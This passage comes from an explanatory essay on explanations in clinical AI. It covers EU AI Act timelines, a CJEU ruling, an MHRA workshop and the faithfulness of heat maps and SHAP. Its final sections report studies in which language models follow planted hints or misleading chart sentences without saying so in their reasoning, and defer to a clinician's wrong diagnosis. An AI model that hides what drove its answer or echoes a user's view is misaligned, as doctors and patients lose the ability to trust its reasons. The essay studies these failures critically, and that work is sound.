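Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not yet apply. The Act was due to take full effect by August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Those laws include the one on medical devices, so the later date applies to most clinical AI, including a sepsis alert that needs outside assessment under device law.

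The delay is partly due to late technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Suppliers therefore have no official standard for what counts as "sufficiently transparent".

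The duties may be narrower than they look, even in August 2028. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where suppliers can rely on existing product law instead of particular AI Act requirements, which could include those in Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26. The Digital Omnibus on AI also exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Suppliers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the invented hospital buys its tool now, it may have to wait until August 2030 for the information Article 13 requires, or longer if it is private and the design stays the same. It would be safer for the hospital to use the contract to require the information it needs.

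A further change could take medical devices out of most of these requirements. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the list of product laws in Annex I. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), medical devices would move from Section A to Section B, where Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply directly. The Digital Omnibus moved only machinery to Section B.

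Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because the Omnibus did not postpone its chapter. But it covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules that class those systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The most natural reading is that patients cannot use the right before then. Many will never be able to use it, because Article 86 does not cover tools that count as high-risk only as medical devices. Emergency triage systems are harder to place because they appear in Annex III but may also be medical devices, according to the Commission's draft guidelines as reported in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

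Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, already applies to the hospital. The hospital must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but it need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. Training nurses on what they can and cannot infer from a feature attribution would be a sensible way to comply.

### The EU court's ruling on automated decisions

EU data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted that right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

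The organisation responsible for personal data must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the data concisely and clearly, according to the judgment quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which is a counterfactual explanation.

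The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it must describe the calculation the company really used, not a plausible alternative. Dun & Bradstreet's real profiling appeared to differ from the result it gave the customer, and the Court held that the company had to account for the discrepancy. The customer cannot check whether an explanation is faithful, but an authority or court is better placed to do so. Under the ruling, a company that objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

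An explanation of this kind can support the claim that someone followed a proper process and can help show that a particular output is wrong, but it would be much weaker evidence that an output is right. IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, stresses that people must be able to understand which of their personal data went into the decision. A patient, for example, might be the only person who can see that a diagnosis in the record belongs to somebody else.

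The ruling probably does not apply to the sepsis alert, because it concerns automated decisions and a nurse decides how to respond to the alert. It could apply if the hospital let software remove patients from a waiting list without anyone reviewing their cases.

### The UK regulator's workshop

Unlike the others, the UK document imposes no duties. It reports on a virtual workshop held in March 2025 for the AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA examines real products with their makers and other experts. The report describes itself as "not a formal MHRA policy position". It is useful as a record of what people from the regulator, the health service, industry and universities expect explanations to do.

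Delegates thought that explanations would build trust, reveal errors and biases before patients came to harm, and let clinicians accept or override a recommendation with confidence. They expected explanations to make it easier for regulators to predict failures and for investigators to establish who was responsible. These are opinions, and the report presents no experiment showing that explanations helped clinicians catch more errors. Delegates also worried that too much detail could overload users and that a little knowledge could make them overconfident. They wanted suppliers to test explanation tools carefully with the people who would use them.

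The same report lists three challenges from the MHRA's earlier work that make some of these hopes look optimistic. First, current methods often add a layer of interpretation without showing how the model works, and the added complexity can increase human error. Second, many explanations are too unclear or too thin to give understanding. If these two criticisms are right, a hospital cannot assume that a supplier's explanation will expose errors. The third challenge is the belief that a readable model must be less accurate. The report calls this belief a myth, which is a reason to consider a model that does not need explanations.

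The workshop's main example, OncoFlow, shows how much can depend on the form of the explanation. OncoFlow suggests cancer treatments in two stages. One model extracts facts from the patient's records, and another matches them to treatments using sources such as national guidelines and clinical trials. Its developers also wrote a statement of how the system works. Delegates considered three forms of explanation:

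- **A written statement** describes the whole system for different readers. Delegates found that current statements often lack detail about how users will interpret them, and suggested a standard template.
- **A step-by-step display** traces the path from the patient's information to the suggested treatment. A clinician could compare the extracted facts with the record and the match with the guideline, so this display could provide evidence that one suggestion is right or wrong.
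- **A SHAP chart** shows which words in a clinical report most affected the facts that the AI extracted. It could help a developer find out whether the model responds to sensible words.

The step-by-step display is the most promising for a clinician because it points to things outside the system that the clinician can check, but it cannot show information missing from the records. Delegates noted that this may include a patient's social circumstances and preferences, and agreed that the display should make gaps in the data clear.

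Delegates were more doubtful about SHAP and LIME, which are also feature attribution methods, because these rely on underlying models that themselves need explaining. They suggested comparing the results of several methods and checking them against what clinicians find plausible, though the second check would test only plausibility.

The MHRA report also cites BS/AAMI 34971:2023, a standard that applies the usual risk management process for medical devices to machine learning. It defines explainability as a system's ability to present the important factors behind a decision in a way that humans can understand, with feature weightings where possible. A manufacturer that cannot fully explain an opaque system should justify this and provide suitable mitigations. A manufacturer's list of feature weightings could support the claim that the model relies on sound features, if the list accurately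 reflects how the model reaches its decisions.

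## Heat maps and feature weights as evidence about a model

Feature weights can be accurate and still easy to misread, because each one measures something narrow about the model. The weights on the invented sepsis screen are SHAP values, which are based on Shapley values from game theory. Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP uses the same method to divide a model's output among its inputs.

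### How SHAP divides a risk score

Suppose a model predicts sepsis from only two inputs, lactate and age. Its average output across all patients is a 10% risk. For one patient, the output is 30% given only her high lactate, 14% given only her age, and 50% given both. SHAP has to divide the 40-point increase from 10% to 50% between lactate and age.

How much each input adds depends on which comes first, so SHAP averages over both orders.

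| Order | Points from lactate | Points from age |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then age | 20 (10% to 30%) | 20 (30% to 50%) |
| Age, then lactate | 36 (14% to 50%) | 4 (10% to 14%) |
| Average | 28 | 12 |

For a model with n inputs, the contribution of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

S is a group of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and f(S) is the model's average output given only that group. The exclamation mark means a factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1). The sum runs over every possible group. Lactate has two, the empty group and age alone, each with a weight of ½. Lactate therefore gets ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (50 − 14), or 28 points.

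*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and proved that it is the only way of splitting an output into a sum that has three properties. The contributions add up exactly to the output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs. These properties are good rules for dividing a number, but they are unrelated to medicine.

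Software usually has to estimate the formula's result, because thirty inputs form over a billion groups. Most models also cannot run with an input left blank, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients. It often does this as if the inputs were independent, which they aren't in real patients. The model may then score combinations that hardly any patient has, such as a very high lactate with otherwise healthy blood chemistry, and those scores affect the weights on the nurse's screen.

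The weights also don't show how inputs work together. In the example, lactate alone adds 20 points, age alone adds 4, and the model adds another 16 only when it has both. SHAP gives half of the 16 to each. It would give the same weights for a different model in which lactate always added 28 points and age always added 12. But across patients of all ages with that lactate level, the first model's average output would be 30% and the second's 38%.

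More importantly, the formula contains only the model's outputs, not what happened to the patient. The contributions would add up just as well for a model trained on the wrong diagnoses, so the 28 points by themselves are no evidence that the alert is right.

They also don't show why lactate affects the model's output. Doctors often order a lactate test because they already suspect sepsis. If the software records a missing test as a distinct value, such as zero, the model can learn to associate having any result with higher risk. The 28 points would then reflect both the high result and the doctor's suspicion, and the screen wouldn't show how much each contributed.

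### LIME and Grad-CAM

LIME, described in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), produces weights by running the model on altered copies of an input. To explain how a model classified a text, the software makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs, using perhaps ten words and counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. For an image, the software greys out patches instead of deleting words.

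Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that they could read which words each one used, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. They also note that LIME cannot explain a model that recognises old photographs by their brown tint, because no patch of the image accounts for the result. The simple sum LIME uses may also fit badly if the model's output changes in a complicated way even among very similar cases. LIME can measure this fit and show it to the user, and a hospital could reasonably ask for the figure.

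Grad-CAM makes heat maps for image networks. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the network's last image-processing layer, which produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording where some pattern appears in the picture. The software then takes three steps:

1. It works out how much the score for a diagnosis, say pneumonia, would rise if the values in each grid rose slightly. This gives each grid a weight.
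2. It multiplies the grids by their weights, adds them up and sets any negative totals to zero.
3. It stretches the result over the image as a layer of colour.

The networks they used had grids of 14 by 14. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell would be 2.5 cm wide, larger than many lung nodules. Setting the negative totals to zero also removes the areas that counted against pneumonia, which a radiologist with doubts might most want to see.

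Selvaraju and colleagues present one of their experiments as a strength of Grad-CAM, but it should worry a supervisor. They altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for people to notice, until the network gave a probability above 99.99% that it showed an airliner. The Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still marked the animals correctly, so a map can pick out the right part of a picture even when the network's output is absurd. They also looked at the network's ordinary errors and remarked that with Grad-CAM "these mistakes seem justifiable". An explanation that makes a mistake seem justifiable is useful to an engineer trying to understand the failure, but much less useful to a radiologist who has to notice it.

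### Tests of whether heat maps are faithful

A network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. Replacing them with random numbers leaves the network unable to recognise anything, so a faithful heat map ought to change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried this on several networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomising one layer after another from the output end. Plain gradient maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the output, changed substantially, and so did Grad-CAM maps. Maps from two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed the same. In maps from a third, Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised many of the layers.

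"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested networks trained on shuffled labels, which could memorise the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Some heat-map methods seem mostly to trace edges, and an ordinary edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced strikingly similar pictures. A clinician who sees a crisp outline of the heart may take it as a sign that the model has found the heart, when the outline comes from the X-ray itself.

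Passing these tests shows only that the map depends on the model somehow. Failing them may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images used. In its experiments, Guided Backpropagation passed on specially made images with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer.

A study of chest X-rays gives some support to that objection. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods, and Guided Backpropagation also passed the randomisation test there. But every method failed at least one of their four criteria. One criterion was how well the map marked the abnormality, scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for maps that covered the abnormal area and little else. For comparison, they also scored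 models trained specifically to locate the abnormality, and a fixed mask showing its average location in earlier patients.

| Method of marking the abnormality | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best heat map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst heat map (Smooth Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average position in earlier patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Model trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

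The fixed mask is the same for everybody and so contains no information about the individual patient, yet for pneumonia it beat seven of the eight heat map methods. XRAI, the one method that did better, failed the randomisation test on both sets of X-rays. The map that would look most convincing to a radiologist therefore depended too little on what the model had learned. Heat maps also varied between two separately trained copies of the same network. For collapsed lungs, the similarity between the copies' maps was 0.64 at best, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.98 for the model trained to locate the problem.

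Another research team compared heat maps with radiologists at locating ten findings on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the true area was on average 24% worse than the radiologists'. The gap was 76% for lung lesions, and the maps did worst on small or oddly shaped abnormalities. The maps beat the radiologists on two findings. The model was excellent at detecting tubes and other devices, but the hottest point on the map fell on the device only about 36% of the time.

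These scores are ambiguous as measures of faithfulness, because a poor score could mean that the map misrepresents a good model or that it accurately represents a bad one. For example, if a model diagnoses a collapsed lung from the chest tube that doctors have already put in to treat it, a faithful map should mark the tube and miss the collapse. A buyer who only wants to know where the abnormality is should follow Arun and colleagues' advice and use a model trained to locate it.

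### When two methods give different reasons

Delegates at the UK regulator's workshop suggested comparing several explanation methods, but it is hard to know what to do when the methods disagree, which seems to happen often. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had encountered such disagreements.

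They then compared six methods on the same predictions. One model used seven facts about criminal defendants to predict a risk score for reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings of those facts were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that facts one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. With a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on how to rank patches of a picture, with a correlation of 0.90, but the rankings from two methods that rank single pixels were almost uncorrelated, at 0.001.

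In some of these disagreements both methods are accurate, because they measure different things. Suppose a sepsis score rises as lactate goes from 1 to 4 and then levels off. For a patient with a lactate of 6, a gradient method gives lactate a weight of zero, because a small change in lactate would not change the score. SHAP gives it a large weight, because 6 is far above average. A nurse who saw only the gradient result would conclude that lactate was irrelevant, and one who saw only the SHAP result would conclude that it was decisive.

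Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods. In 86% of the responses, participants either relied on a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or in effect did not know which to choose. A hospital is unlikely to have a better way to choose between conflicting explanations.

Agreement between explanation methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. LIME and SHAP work in similar ways, so they can share the same mistakes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also describes a way for developers to train models so that explanation methods agree more. That may spare users some confusion, but a buyer can no longer treat agreement as an independent check if the supplier has trained for it.

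### What newer imaging studies add

The networks in these tests are old, but newer work has mostly not overturned the results. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which model had produced them. Thirty-seven marked the right slice of the scan, and none marked the core of the lesion. The exact figures deserve some caution because the study used only one radiologist and aimed to present a rival model with better maps, but these limitations don't easily explain why all 150 maps missed the core.

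*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* reviewed 14 studies and found that testing is still limited. Five studies checked only whether the explanations looked plausible, seven measured them on the developers' own data, and two tested them on outside data. None measured the effect on the people reading the mammograms. In one benchmark the review cites, Grad-CAM scored 0.41 on whether the hottest point fell inside the lesion. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) is a wider review of 51 imaging studies in which clinicians judged explanations. It linked attributions more often to clinicians' favourable opinions than to better decisions.

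The measures used to score explanations can also be misleading. Brima and Atemkeng (2024), in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, scored explanations of a chest X-ray model and found that a random mask got 0.683 and Grad-CAM got 0.594. They urge caution with the metric, which seems right. A supplier that offers a single faithfulness score should have to show what a random map would score.

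Perhaps the most useful recent change is that researchers now alter the image and see how the model's output changes. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a tool that makes realistic edits to chest X-rays. If adding signs of one disease to an X-ray also raises the model's score for an unrelated disease, the model is relying on something it shouldn't. Unlike a heat map, this test does not require anyone to guess what a bright patch means.

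### Faults that people found by reading many explanations

Heat maps and feature weights have worked better for people auditing a model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

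Most of the explanations that changed the students' minds were for correct predictions. An explanation that highlights the snow beside a correctly identified wolf shows that the model will go wrong when the snow is missing, not that the animal is a husky.

In another of their experiments, a model that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism got 94% right on posts it had not seen, but only 57% right on web pages about the same subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which happened to appear almost entirely in the atheism posts. A version trained on cleaned-up data scored lower on the posts, at 89%, but higher on the web pages, at 69%. Anyone choosing by the scores on posts would have picked the worse model, but people with no training in machine learning mostly picked the better one after reading explanations of a few posts. A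 procurement panel is in a similar position when a supplier has tested its tool only on data from the hospitals that supplied the training data.

Heat maps helped Selvaraju and colleagues find a fault that they had not planted. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses with pictures from a search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test. The heat maps suggested that it was using faces and hairstyles. The researchers confirmed the fault by counting the training pictures and retraining the network. The count showed that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and accuracy rose to 90% after they added more female doctors and male nurses.

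*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known medical case, a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. The model added up a separate score for each fact about the patient, so a doctor could look at the score for asthma without SHAP or LIME. An earlier project had found the same pattern in a set of learned rules. Its researchers then decided against using a more accurate neural network because they could not tell what other patterns of that kind it had learned. A SHAP chart covering thousands of patients might have revealed the asthma pattern in an opaque model.

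*CovidAID* (2020) describes a network for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its developers made heat maps to help rule out overfitting and to check that the network attended to the features a radiologist would consider right. They published some of the maps for patients with the disease. This was a sensible precaution, but a few plausible maps could not rule out a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease.

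In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* that models trained to detect COVID-19 in X-rays relied on shortcuts. Developers had often taken the COVID-19 X-rays from one set of hospitals and the other X-rays from elsewhere, so a model could use any difference between the hospitals to predict the disease. Heat maps highlighted features such as the text markers that radiographers place on the film. The models also did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals, which confirmed that they were using shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues warned against relying on outside testing alone, because a shortcut that also works at the new hospital will not lower the model's score there.

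The same group later audited AI classifiers for skin lesions. They used a generative model to alter pictures until a classifier's output changed, then asked dermatologists what was different. The classifiers responded to patterns of pigment, as dermatologists do, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. The effect of colour balance would have been hard to show on a heat map, because colour balance has no specific location in a picture.

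### Raising suspicions and vouching for an output

In these cases the fault was visible or the auditors had a good idea of what to look for. In a 2022 paper, *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim tested explanations when neither was true. They trained models to rely on artefacts they had added to the images, then examined whether explanations would reveal this to someone who did not know what the artefact was. The methods did badly, especially when the artefact was something like a background blur. Attributions also falsely suggested that some models relied on an artefact.

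Attributions are useful for raising suspicions about a model, but they miss some faults and suggest others that aren't there. They are still better at raising suspicions than at giving reassurance. Suppose, for illustration, that a faulty model's heat maps highlight a text marker on 20% of X-rays, and a sound model's maps do so by accident on 1%. A single map with a highlighted marker is 20 times as likely to come from the faulty model. A single clean map is only about 1.24 times as likely to come from the sound one (99% against 80%), so it offers little reassurance.

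An auditor can learn more by reading many maps. If the X-rays are independent, 20 clean maps in a row would occur about 82% of the time with the sound model and about 1% of the time with the faulty one, a ratio of about 71. Explanations can therefore be evidence that a model is sound, but they only help rule out faults that would show up on the map. If the model relies on blur or colour balance, the maps may look clean however many the auditor reads.

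None of this shows whether a particular patient has pneumonia. The wolf model was right eight times out of ten while relying on snow, and a model that uses only the lungs will still misclassify some X-rays. If the map for one patient is brightest over a text marker, the radiologist does have good reason to disregard that output and read the X-ray afresh. But a bright patch over the lung doesn't justify an equal increase in trust, since it could easily appear when the output is wrong.

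Even strong critics accept a similar division. Afroogh and colleagues want the field to stop using post-hoc explanations to win users' trust, but they agree that these explanations are useful for debugging. A SHAP chart may therefore be most useful in a technical review before purchase, not on the nurse's screen, though I expect some suppliers to resist this conclusion.

For the invented sepsis tool, the hospital could ask for the SHAP values of several thousand past patients and sort them by lactate result. If a normal lactate still raises patients' scores, the model may be treating the order for the test as a sign of sepsis. The hospital could check this by measuring accuracy only on scores produced before a doctor ordered any tests or treatment for sepsis.

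## Reasons written by language models

SHAP calculates its weights by a fixed procedure, whether or not a doctor would find the result sensible. A language model's written reasons don't come from such a calculation. The model writes them one word or part of a word at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. It produces a reason such as "consider a leak at the join" in the same way as an answer such as "sepsis likely", so the reasons are further output from the model under review. Developers train these models on human writing and on people's ratings of answers, so the reasons are usually fluent whether or not they describe what produced the answer.

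Patients may find it especially hard to tell good answers from bad ones. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) collected three commercial models' answers to 30 patients' questions. Five physicians rated some models clearly more accurate than others, but ten laypeople gave all three similarly favourable ratings for trustworthiness.

Reasons that a language model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. A chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before or with its answer, can influence the answer if it comes first, because the model then works from both that text and the question. But the model might have given the same answer without it.

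Clinicians often cannot read a model's chain of thought. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI supplies summaries of its models' reasoning but not the raw text. Anthropic's models can return the full text, a summary or nothing, and the default varies by model. Lack and colleagues add that a smaller model may write the summary. A hospital should ask which text its staff will see, since results from tests of the full reasoning may not apply to a summary or to the final response.

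### Adding a cue and reading the reasons

One way to test written reasons is to change a model's answer on purpose and see whether the reasons mention what changed it:

1. Researchers put a question to the model and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a cue that points to a different option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B."
3. They pick out the cases in which the answer moved to that option.
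4. They check whether the reasons mention the cue.

If a model switches its answer when only a cue in the question has changed, the cue probably caused the switch, though a model's answers also vary a little from run to run. Reasons that don't mention the cue therefore probably omit what changed the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced a test of whether a model's explanation mentions a bias in its prompt. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the right answer was always option A. Both models became more likely to choose A and wrote plausible arguments for it. Of the 426 explanations for biased answers that the researchers read, only one mentioned the bias.

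Chen, Benton and colleagues repeated the test with six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both rates are much higher than one in 426, but both models still omitted the hint in most cases.

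Tests on medical questions have found similar problems in newer models. Afolabi and colleagues added explicit hints to 100 medical exam questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint in 51% of cases, but the other two models' almost never did. The researchers searched for mentions automatically and may have missed subtle ones. Mentioning the hint did not make Claude much harder to mislead. Newer models may no longer be susceptible to the answer-position trick. When every example had the right answer in position B, the three models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases.

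Patients' charts can contain misleading statements. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, give the example of a wrong diagnosis that staff copy from one progress note to the next until it reads as confirmed history. They added one sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, either a fabricated clinical claim in favour of a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct, a kind of statement nobody writes in a chart. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the fabricated claim and 49% after the bare assertion. An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, but one attributed to the patient raised it by only 4.

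For 1,153 of the questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad also checked whether the model's response mentioned the added sentence.

| Model | Responses that did not mention the fabricated claim | Share of these that chose the wrong option | Responses that did not mention the bare assertion | Share of these that chose the wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (small version) | 10% | 9% | 73% | 88% |
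| gpt-oss-120b | 54% | 15% | 93% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 2% | 87% | 61% |

When a bare assertion pointed to the wrong option, about 53 of every 100 GPT-5.4 responses chose that option without mentioning the assertion (61% of 87%). But responses that didn't mention a fabricated claim had usually not followed it. A doctor who reads a response with no sign of outside influence can't tell whether the model ignored a misleading note or relied on it.

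Full reasoning is also available for the first two models in the table, and it mentioned the added sentence in 81% to 98% of cases. Chen and colleagues' lower rates are consistent with this because they counted only the answers that a hint had changed, and some of their hints were less conspicuous.

Researchers disagree about whether reasons that omit a cue are unfaithful. A cue might lead a model to consider an option more closely and find real arguments for it, just as a colleague's remark might lead a doctor to do so. Linzmayer and Elhadad studied 40 cases in which the small DeepSeek model followed the cue without mentioning it in its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at various points, pasted the opening part under the same question without the cue, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any remaining bias towards the wrong option had to come from the pasted text. The wrong answer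 typically reached a 50% probability about a third of the way through the reasoning after a fabricated claim, and about 70% of the way through after a bare assertion.

In these cases, the written reasoning helped produce the wrong answer, but a reader could not have learned from it that a misleading sentence had started the error. The experiment covers only one small model. It also had no matched set of ordinary reasoning for comparison, so the later rise after bare assertions may just reflect when this model normally settles on an answer.

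### Editing the reasons or the patient's facts

Written reasons can also include things that made no difference to the answer. Researchers look for these by editing either the reasoning or the case. To edit the reasoning, they remove the final answer from a chain of thought, delete or alter a step, and have the model continue from the edited text. If the answer stays the same whatever they edit, it probably did not depend on the written reasoning. To edit the case, they change a fact, for example from "reports fever" to "does not report fever", and have the model start again. They check whether the new reasons reflect the changed fact and whether the answer changes.

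In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on medical exam questions. Damaging the models' written reasoning changed accuracy by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of them. The researchers also changed clinically meaningful facts in the questions. Among the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 73% of cases. For example, when they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, a small Llama model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

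Several caveats apply to the 73%. Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions and thought the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so a model that kept its answer was usually not making a mistake. The more worrying result is that the new reasons mentioned the changed fact only about 10% of the time, although a model could take a fact into account without repeating it. Most of the models were also small or old, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy them in late 2026. These models did about as well on the exam questions without written reasoning, but the reasoning might matter more in a long, complicated case that a model could not solve without it.

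Afolabi and colleagues ran a related test on their three commercial models. The models had to give an exact quotation from the question with each reason, and the researchers blanked out the quoted passages one at a time. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. In a similar test by Bolla and colleagues, 23% of answers changed. Both figures could be low because several clues pointed to the same diagnosis.

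Afolabi and colleagues also conclude, less convincingly, that removing a cited passage improved answers more often than it harmed them. They compared the rate at which wrong answers became right with the rate at which right answers became wrong, but few answers were wrong to begin with. ChatGPT-5 got only about eight of the 100 questions wrong. Overall accuracy also fell slightly for all three models when passages were missing.

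A hospital cannot confirm one model's reasons by finding a second model that gives the same answer. In Bolla and colleagues' study, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 9% of the clinical concepts they cited. Part of that gap may come from wording, if the score counted two names for one concept as different.

When Bolla and colleagues asked a single model the same question ten times, it mostly cited different concepts. An incident investigator who reruns the tool to find out why it raised an alert might therefore get a new set of reasons, so the hospital should keep the text that the nurse saw at the time.

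### Reasons that agree with the doctor

If a surgeon has written "probably a leak" in a patient's notes and the hospital's language model then produces "consider a leak at the join", a nurse may take the model's output as a second opinion that supports the surgeon's.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that a model's opinion is independent once it has read a clinician's. The researchers tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone, then again after reading a clinician's lists and being told to do its own analysis. The share of runs in which the model's list had at least three items in common with the clinician's rose from 66% to 94% for diagnoses and from 20%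 to 54% for next steps.

When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, models shown the list included that diagnosis about 20 percentage points more often than they had on their own, partly because they copied it. When the list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it about 5 points less often on average. The drop was 30 points for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and zero for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting.

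Expert raters had judged that some of the next steps the misleading clinician suggested could lead to a patient's death. GPT-4o recommended 78% of those steps at least once in 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting recommended 11%.

Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with each model about its diagnosis. Readers can use the results to estimate how much a doctor should learn when a model switches to the doctor's view.

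| Model | Switched when the clinician was right and the model wrong | Switched when the clinician was wrong and the model right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.03 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26% to 28% | 6% to 7% | about 4 |

If GPT-4o switches to the clinician's diagnosis, the clinician should be hardly any more confident in it, however good the model's reasons sound. A switch by GPT-5 is real evidence that the clinician is right. The drawback is that GPT-5 also kept its wrong diagnosis in nearly three-quarters of the cases where the clinician argued for the correct one.

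Lopez and colleagues measured recommendations and did not test whether the written reasons were faithful. But their results imply that reasons that agree with a doctor are much weaker evidence if the model has seen the doctor's opinion first. They also note that clinicians get little feedback on whether a model's agreement is genuine.

For models that conform easily, they suggest getting the model's diagnosis before telling it the doctor's. This is sensible for a chatbot but harder with a tool that reads the patient's notes, which already contain other doctors' opinions. They also found that adding a statement that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had lost to misleading input. A supplier could build such a statement into its software, and a buyer could test whether it works.

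### Errors that written reasons can expose

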